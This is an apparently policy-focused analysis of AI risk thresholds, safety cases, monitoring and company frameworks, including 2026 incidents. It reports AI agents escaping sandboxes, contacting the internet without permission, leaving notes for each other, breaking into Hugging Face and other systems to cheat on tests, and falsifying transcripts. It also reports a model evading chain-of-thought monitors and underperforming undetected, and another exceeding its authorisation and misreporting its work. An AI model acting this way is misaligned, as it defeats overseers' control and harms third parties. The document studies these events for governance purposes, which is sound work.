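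They raise two other objections besides the unreliability of risk estimates. A general-purpose model has too many uses, good and bad, for anyone to trace them all, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, a developer with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 could reach 1 in 100,000 by assuming that attempts are five times rarer, and that assumption would be hard to disprove.

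They want the risk estimate to be one consideration among several, not a strict rule, even when a company uses a risk threshold only to help set a capability threshold. They would give the estimate more weight if estimates improved, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

This advice is sensible for a company that has to make a decision next month, but less satisfactory for a legislature that wants a target, because a capability threshold is only as good as the reason for setting it at that level. If nobody can say whether a score of 60% on a laboratory test corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million, a model that scores 59% passes without anyone knowing whether it is safe.

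### How much a clean record proves

A developer might instead point out that its models have never contributed to a disaster. Statistics can tell us how much that proves. If harmful events happen independently at a steady rate of λ per system-year (one system in use for one year), the chance of seeing none in *n* system-years is *e^(−λn)*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

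*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n*

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer needs about 30,000 system-years without an event, or about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. One event raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of system-years, so the developer would need about 47,000 system-years to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

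A model that its developer replaces after six months provides half a system-year. Its clean record shows only that the rate is below about six disasters a year, a bound too high to be useful. Fifty such models would together provide 25 system-years and a bound of 12% a year, but only if the models are similar enough to combine their records.

Counting every running copy as a separate system does not solve the problem. A developer with 100,000 copies in use would accumulate 30,000 copy-years in less than four months, but the copies share the same weaknesses, so a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will usually defeat those of every copy. The result would also limit only the risk per copy, when the total risk is what matters. A yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 per copy allows ten disasters a year across 100,000 copies.

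The formula is more useful for tests of safeguards. If testers make 300 simulated attempts to get weapons advice and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%. In the example above, a success rate of 1% is just low enough to meet the target of 1 in 100,000. A few hundred tests can therefore replace 300,000 years of observation, but only if the other two inputs are right and the simulated attempts resemble real ones.

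### How safety cases use argument in place of statistics

A clean record is one reason to believe that a system is safe. Engineers may also know how it works and what would stop it if it failed. A safety case sets out such reasons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so even a good safety case depends on someone having decided which risks are unacceptable.

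A developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that barriers around the model would contain it if it misbehaved, or that training has made the model unlikely to misbehave. Any of these arguments can make up for a lot of missing data. For example, if a model fails the easiest questions about viruses, no one needs to wait 30,000 years to learn whether it can guide someone through making a virus.

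The argument that a model lacks the ability to cause harm stops working as models improve, and OpenAI does not consider either of the other arguments sufficient by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledged that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to act as people intend) to prevent harm during research. The company relied heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, but concluded that it should not rely on them alone after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now combines alignment and isolation with monitoring, and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that staff can find the gaps.

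Evidence about one system may not apply to the next. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let some employees use a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved badly in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. A safety case written before the trial could have included good results on every existing test and still been wrong.

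The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Apollo Research (2026) identifies models' awareness of evaluations as a challenge.

The risk from a mistake in a safety argument can be larger than the risk the argument estimates. For example, a safety case might put the yearly risk at 1 in 1 million but have a 1% chance of resting on a false assumption. If the risk is 1 in 100 when the assumption is false, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft contained a mistake of this kind. More tests of the model do little to reduce the risk from such a mistake unless they can expose the false assumption.

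Khlaaf and Myers West make a more basic criticism, that AI companies and AI safety groups borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering and give them weaker meanings, which makes a product appear to meet standards it does not meet. The danger is real, especially if a law accepts any document titled "safety case". A legislature could reduce the danger by specifying what the document must prove and letting an independent reviewer reject it.

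### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

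The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, check their training data, and track whether the model recognises tests. They should attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They should also have a live monitoring system that can alert an employee and pause a run.

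According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. Missing evidence would therefore be a reason to stop, which is not the case with most capability triggers.

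The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, and wanted attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He is right about attempts, because if a sandbox stops 20 escapes, it has worked each time, but the attempts are also evidence against any claim that the model will not try to escape.

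Viewed as a target, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer's own staff judge the proof. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's November post extends the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release.

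*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices and that risks were now emerging during development itself.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitoring system can check those steps for signs that the model plans to cheat or evade a restriction. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is much easier to monitor if it writes "I will edit the test so that it passes" than if it edits the test without mentioning it.

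When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The model card calls the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

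These findings come mostly from tests in which people told Astra to hide its behaviour, so they do not show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct. Fewer flags can mean better behaviour or worse detection. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 90 cases from one and 45 from the other, the second would appear twice as safe. OpenAI has other tests that support its conclusion, but a regulator who looked only at the number of flags could not tell better behaviour from worse detection.

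Monitorability could fall further if companies change how models work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can happen in internal calculations that people cannot read. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

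On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each of a series of capability thresholds, the first of which would concern monitoring. The plan uses a capability trigger to decide when a developer must prove that it meets a target.

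OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity therefore shares some of the weaknesses of training compute and is harder to verify.

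Continuous monitoring is expensive but possible. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion running its models would pay about $200 million to monitor all of that use. A law requiring continuous monitoring would impose this cost on every developer, so careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

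### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model cannot check most of a safety case. For example, if the developer claims that it monitored every training run, someone has to read the logs to check whether the monitor was ever off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

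*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. It concludes that even the best current third-party assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. Verifying a maintained target requires something close to the highest level, because an auditor who visits once a year can miss a breach that lasts a month.

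One way to show that a system is in a safe state is to place evaluators inside the company that develops it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists pre-release evaluations among five current safeguards against misuse. The following month, GovAI published a paper on embedded assessments, which it expects to allow deeper and more flexible study of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. An embedded evaluator could watch how staff respond to an alert, ask for a new test when a model changes, and talk to engineers who disagree with the safety case.

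*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI developers, as the government does at major banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would first publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level, so the examiners could judge a company against more than its own rules.

Embedded evaluators would achieve less if they had access but no authority. Bank supervisors knew about the problems at most failing banks long before the banks failed, but often did not act. An embedded evaluator needs a legal right to report directly to a regulator, and the regulator needs a duty to respond. Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them and who can edit their findings. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and a similar arrangement for embedded evaluators would undermine that independence.

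### Narrower targets that people can test

A legislature could instead set targets for specific properties that make a disaster less likely and that an inspector can test:

| Target | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working shutdown | Stop running systems without warning and time the result | Stolen copies, and whether anyone would give the order in time |
| Secure weights | Have skilled attackers try to copy them; check encryption and limits on outgoing data | Stronger attackers and disloyal employees |
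| Staying within authorised scope | Give agents tasks with tempting shortcuts and place decoys outside the permitted area | Unfamiliar tasks, and models that recognise the test |

Shutdown is the easiest of these to test. OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An inspector could time this in surprise drills, and after 300 successful drills under realistic conditions, the 3/*n* formula puts the failure rate below 1%. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, so if the monitors take an hour to notice a problem, the model can act for that hour as well.

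US agencies already recommend similar checks. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. They advise operators to confirm that shutdown mechanisms, monitors and other barriers work before restarting agents after an incident (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). A legislature could make these checks compulsory.

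The security of model weights is harder to prove, because one team's failure to steal them doesn't show that another team would fail. A single theft would also breach the target permanently. An inspector can still check specific protections. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. The federal agencies advise operators to pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy weights. A limit on outgoing data also has a measurable effect. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the servers that store them can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief using that connection would need about 1,000 days to copy them all.

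Staying within authorised scope means doing only what the user or operator has allowed. The agencies recommend that operators define what each agent may do and place "canaries", or decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. Staying within scope is especially useful as a target because a new version of a model can lose this property. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than a month after Astra's release, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests for every version.

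Even a system that passes many tests could commit frequent breaches. If a model completed 54,000 representative tasks without exceeding its scope, the 95% upper bound on its breach rate would be about one in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents performed 1 million tasks a day would have about 55 breaches a day. Most might be trivial, such as opening the wrong file, so a law should set stricter limits for serious breaches, such as attacking another company's computers.

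All three properties help mainly with theft and loss of control. A model could shut down on command, remain securely stored and never exceed its instructions, yet still explain to an authorised user how to make a weapon. A law would have to deal with that danger separately, for example with a capability trigger that requires stronger safeguards against misuse.

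## What happened when AI companies crossed their own thresholds

AI companies wrote capability triggers for themselves before any legislature did, and by 2026 their models had begun to reach them. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might be at the highest danger level in the company's policy. It slowed its work on the model, strengthened the safeguards and released it within a month of the warning. Anthropic added safeguards at one threshold and later dropped its promise to pause if safeguards for the next ones were not ready.

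Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy rested on if-then commitments, each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023.

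### How the companies' thresholds differ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three companies had written about cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

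Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided. The company dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests its models for cyberattack capabilities.

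Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's levels as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based. To estimate the outcome, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjust for how widely the company releases the model.

Suppose a model can automate attacks on ordinary company networks, which OpenAI would classify as High. Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, and each success does $1 million of damage. The model then adds $200 million of harm a year. If publishing the weights made that harm ten times larger, it would reach $2 billion a year. With "severe" set at $1 billion, the model would cross Google DeepMind's threshold only if the developer published the weights. It would not cross any Anthropic cyber threshold either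 way. Google DeepMind's threshold gives no figure for "severe", so outsiders would have to guess one to do this calculation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for weapons and for automated research, but these also differ:

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training |
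| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | Lets a well-funded team do without the rare specialists it would otherwise have to recruit |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Critical: fully automates research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

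A model that helped a leading specialist design a new pathogen, but could not substitute for such a specialist, might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without meeting Anthropic's. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for halting development at the Critical level for biology until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When a model reaches the threshold for new weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

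### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

OpenAI loosened one of its release rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The April 2025 version of its framework dropped the medium level and lets OpenAI release a model rated High once the company judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

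For all three Critical thresholds, the framework's first instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not yet have such a standard. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. A post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that the document was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities, a gap that became important sixteen months later.

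### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and monitored all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

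OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

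OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw). Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

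The designation required judgement because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not many, but it accepted the label, which brought delays and extra scrutiny.

OpenAI began the release two days later. Organisations in an OpenAI access programme got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on defence.

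The table sets these events against the framework of 2025.

| What the framework said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of new controls, and continued other work on Astra |
| Expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still revising it on 18 August, and judged Astra by the 2025 definitions on 1 September |
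| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development and before release | Judged on 1 September that the safeguards for release did so |

OpenAI can defend its decision to continue some of the work. On 7 August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and it announced stricter controls the same day. If those controls counted as the missing standard, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. But this reading lets the company end a halt by writing its own standard when every week of delay is expensive. A stricter reading would have required OpenAI to finish and publish the standard before resuming. The framework's wording does not settle which reading is right, and no outsider had the authority to decide.

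Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI therefore had more than two years to decide what a Critical model would require, but it still had to design much of its response after the trigger was met. A statute could avoid this by requiring developers to file their safeguards for the next level before training a model that might reach it.

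The trigger led OpenAI to add monitoring for all uses of Astra with tools after its finding on 7 August. The company's other changes are harder to attribute to the trigger, because the Hugging Face attack less than a month earlier would have led to tighter security anyway. The response was also much faster than new legislation would have been.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI gave figures to support its claim that the remaining risk was acceptable. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra did so in none.

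A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement but not a strong barrier by itself. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an 80% chance of getting through within 18 attempts, compared with three for Sol. The attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, and its monitoring for suspicious accounts. But the framework sets no number for "sufficiently minimize", so readers cannot tell from these results whether a refusal rate of 80% would also have been enough, or whether 99% should have been required.

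Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. These interruptions do much less harm than withholding the model would, which is one reason a company can accept a graded response more easily than a ban.

### Anthropic's first threshold and the end of its pledge

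Anthropic's trigger had already led it to apply stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025. The company did so even though it could not establish whether its newest models would seriously help someone with modest skills to make a biological or chemical weapon. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous questions and answers, and it found the cost reasonable. A trigger that applied "unless testing rules out" the ability would likewise require safeguards when testing is inconclusive.

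Anthropic kept changing its policy as its models improved. In October 2024 it replaced its fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, and removed a sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In May 2025, the month it applied ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop. It reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards than from employees who stole the model.

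Some revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes. Each revision that loosened it also had a plausible reason. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company eased a rule because it had learned something or because it was about to break the rule, since it would publish much the same explanation either way.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

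- Tests had left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that the biological risk was low nor that it was high. This made a weak case for persuading governments and rivals to act.
- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had not followed as the company had hoped.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

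Anthropic added in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This last argument has force, since a halt is harder to justify if rivals would release equally dangerous models anyway. But it is a reason to doubt only promises by single companies, and it supports legal triggers that stop every developer at once. Anthropic accepts this, since it thinks third parties should eventually judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

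Critics focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and treated the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwires in 2024, advocated the revision. He was not at Anthropic when it made the promises, and he now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

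For anyone deciding how far to rely on such policies, thezvi's objection matters more, even if Karnofsky is right that the old commitments were badly designed. Anthropic withdrew the pledge after 29 months, before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become hardest. Legislators who had relied on the pledge instead of passing a law would have had neither in place.

### When Anthropic would still delay

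Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If five companies are about to build highly capable models and only four have excellent safeguards, the fifth company's carelessness releases Anthropic from the promise in both situations. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but does not commit to one.

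"Highly capable" also refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could replace weapons specialists but not AI researchers would not trigger either promise. That threshold has itself been hard to define. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

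Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, on 9 June, it stated in its system card (a safety report published with a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treats the threshold for known weapons as reached, but judged that the model had not reached the one for new weapons.

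The two statements are compatible under the revised wording, which sets the threshold at a model's ability to functionally replace rare specialists. A model can help a well-funded team a great deal without replacing such specialists. But if a company revises a threshold two weeks before reporting a result against it, people may be suspicious, even if the revision was an improvement. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report results under both the old and new wording for the first few models after a change.

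Crossing the second threshold would have changed less than its name suggests. Anthropic recommends that safeguards across the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to get past them or misuse stolen weights, but its own plan commits it only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a required condition

OpenAI's decision on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it depended on the model lacking a property that the company required of anything it released, rather than on the model reaching a new level of danger. The model had improved at finishing complex tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra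 model release over safety concerns*. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

This is the closest example in the companies' record to a target in operation. A trigger based on capability alone could have missed the problem, since a model can become less obedient without becoming more capable. The requirement also applied to an update of a product OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier, when a company might assume that the old safety evidence still held.

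The two forms partly overlap in this case. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misconduct by any model with High or Critical abilities, and one way OpenAI can meet this duty is to show that the model reliably follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra had kept its predecessor's cyber skills, the Critical trigger would already have created a duty to control the behaviour that it failed to control. This resembles the design in which a trigger imposes a target.

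OpenAI has not published the level that the model missed, and choosing one is hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain described a trade-off with "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. A developer could meet a strict limit on exceeding instructions with a model that stopped to ask permission at every step, but customers would then look for a less cautious product.

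Withholding the model also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and continued to refine the underlying model. The decision is better evidence that a company will delay an upgrade than that it would give up its only leading product.

### Who judged the companies

In each of these cases the company wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders accept or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers already pose.

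Under Anthropic's policy, the trust can request an external review of a risk report, and a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. But a full external review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, and none of these reviewers can stop a release.

Both policies allow for commercial pressure. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, as long as OpenAI publicly admits the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays safer than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced Astra's designation, but under it the strength of a safeguard can depend on what the least careful competitor does.

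The companies also keep their most ambitious promises apart from the documents they use to comply with the law. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. It describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic also handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. If OpenAI had plainly ignored its instruction to halt, California's attorney general might have had to persuade a court that the instruction was part of the legally binding framework. If the court agreed, the maximum penalty for one violation would have been $1 million.

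These cases are too few to show how often voluntary triggers work, and they come from companies that chose to publish their findings. A developer that tested lightly, or privately decided that a model was just below its threshold, would leave no comparable record. The cases are more useful for identifying weaknesses in triggers, such as safeguards that companies don't write until the threshold is near, or definitions that companies change just before a result.

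Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, with a shared way of measuring them. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. They think this is feasible for cyber risks, at about OpenAI's High level, and for automated research, where their proposed measure already covers how all three companies word their thresholds. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a defensible number. Even the feasible thresholds would need an overseer with the power to audit and penalise companies, which none of the voluntary policies provides.

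## Whether the incidents of 2026 would have triggered the laws

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. None of these breaches is known to have killed anyone or caused $1 billion of damage, so most of the incident triggers in American laws and bills would not clearly have applied. The EU's reporting duty probably covered the most serious breach, though only on a generous reading of the law. If OpenAI had been under a standing duty to keep its agents contained, it would have violated that duty more than six weeks before the most serious breach, but nobody outside the company would have known.

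### What happened in the three cases

The most serious case began during training at OpenAI in May and ended with an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
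| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices notes and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server and resumed its tests of hacking ability; agents regain internet access |
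| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and discloses this |

Most of the attack came from agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. The agents were largely trying to cheat on test tasks they could not solve. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined in, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

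LawAI also describes a breach in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a non-public government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September.

In the third case, three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident, and Google has revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May.

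### How the legal tests apply

The table applies five tests to the three cases. When few facts are public, as with the Medicare portal, the result depends on details such as which model the agent used.

| Test | Status at the time | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incident | In force | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
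| EU AI Act: serious incident, as the Act defines it | In force | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU AI Act: serious incident, as the Commission reads it | In force, but the reading is not binding | Would probably apply | Arguable | Arguable |
| H.R. 9917: covered incident | Not law | Arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol, no for the internal model | Arguable | Arguable |
| AEGIS draft: power to halt a model | Not law | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

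New York and Illinois use the same list of incidents as California, so the same kinds of incidents would trigger their laws once they take effect in 2027.

### California's clause on deception

Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, could apply to the Hugging Face breach. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, as LawAI notes, and many got around the controls that isolated them. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software.

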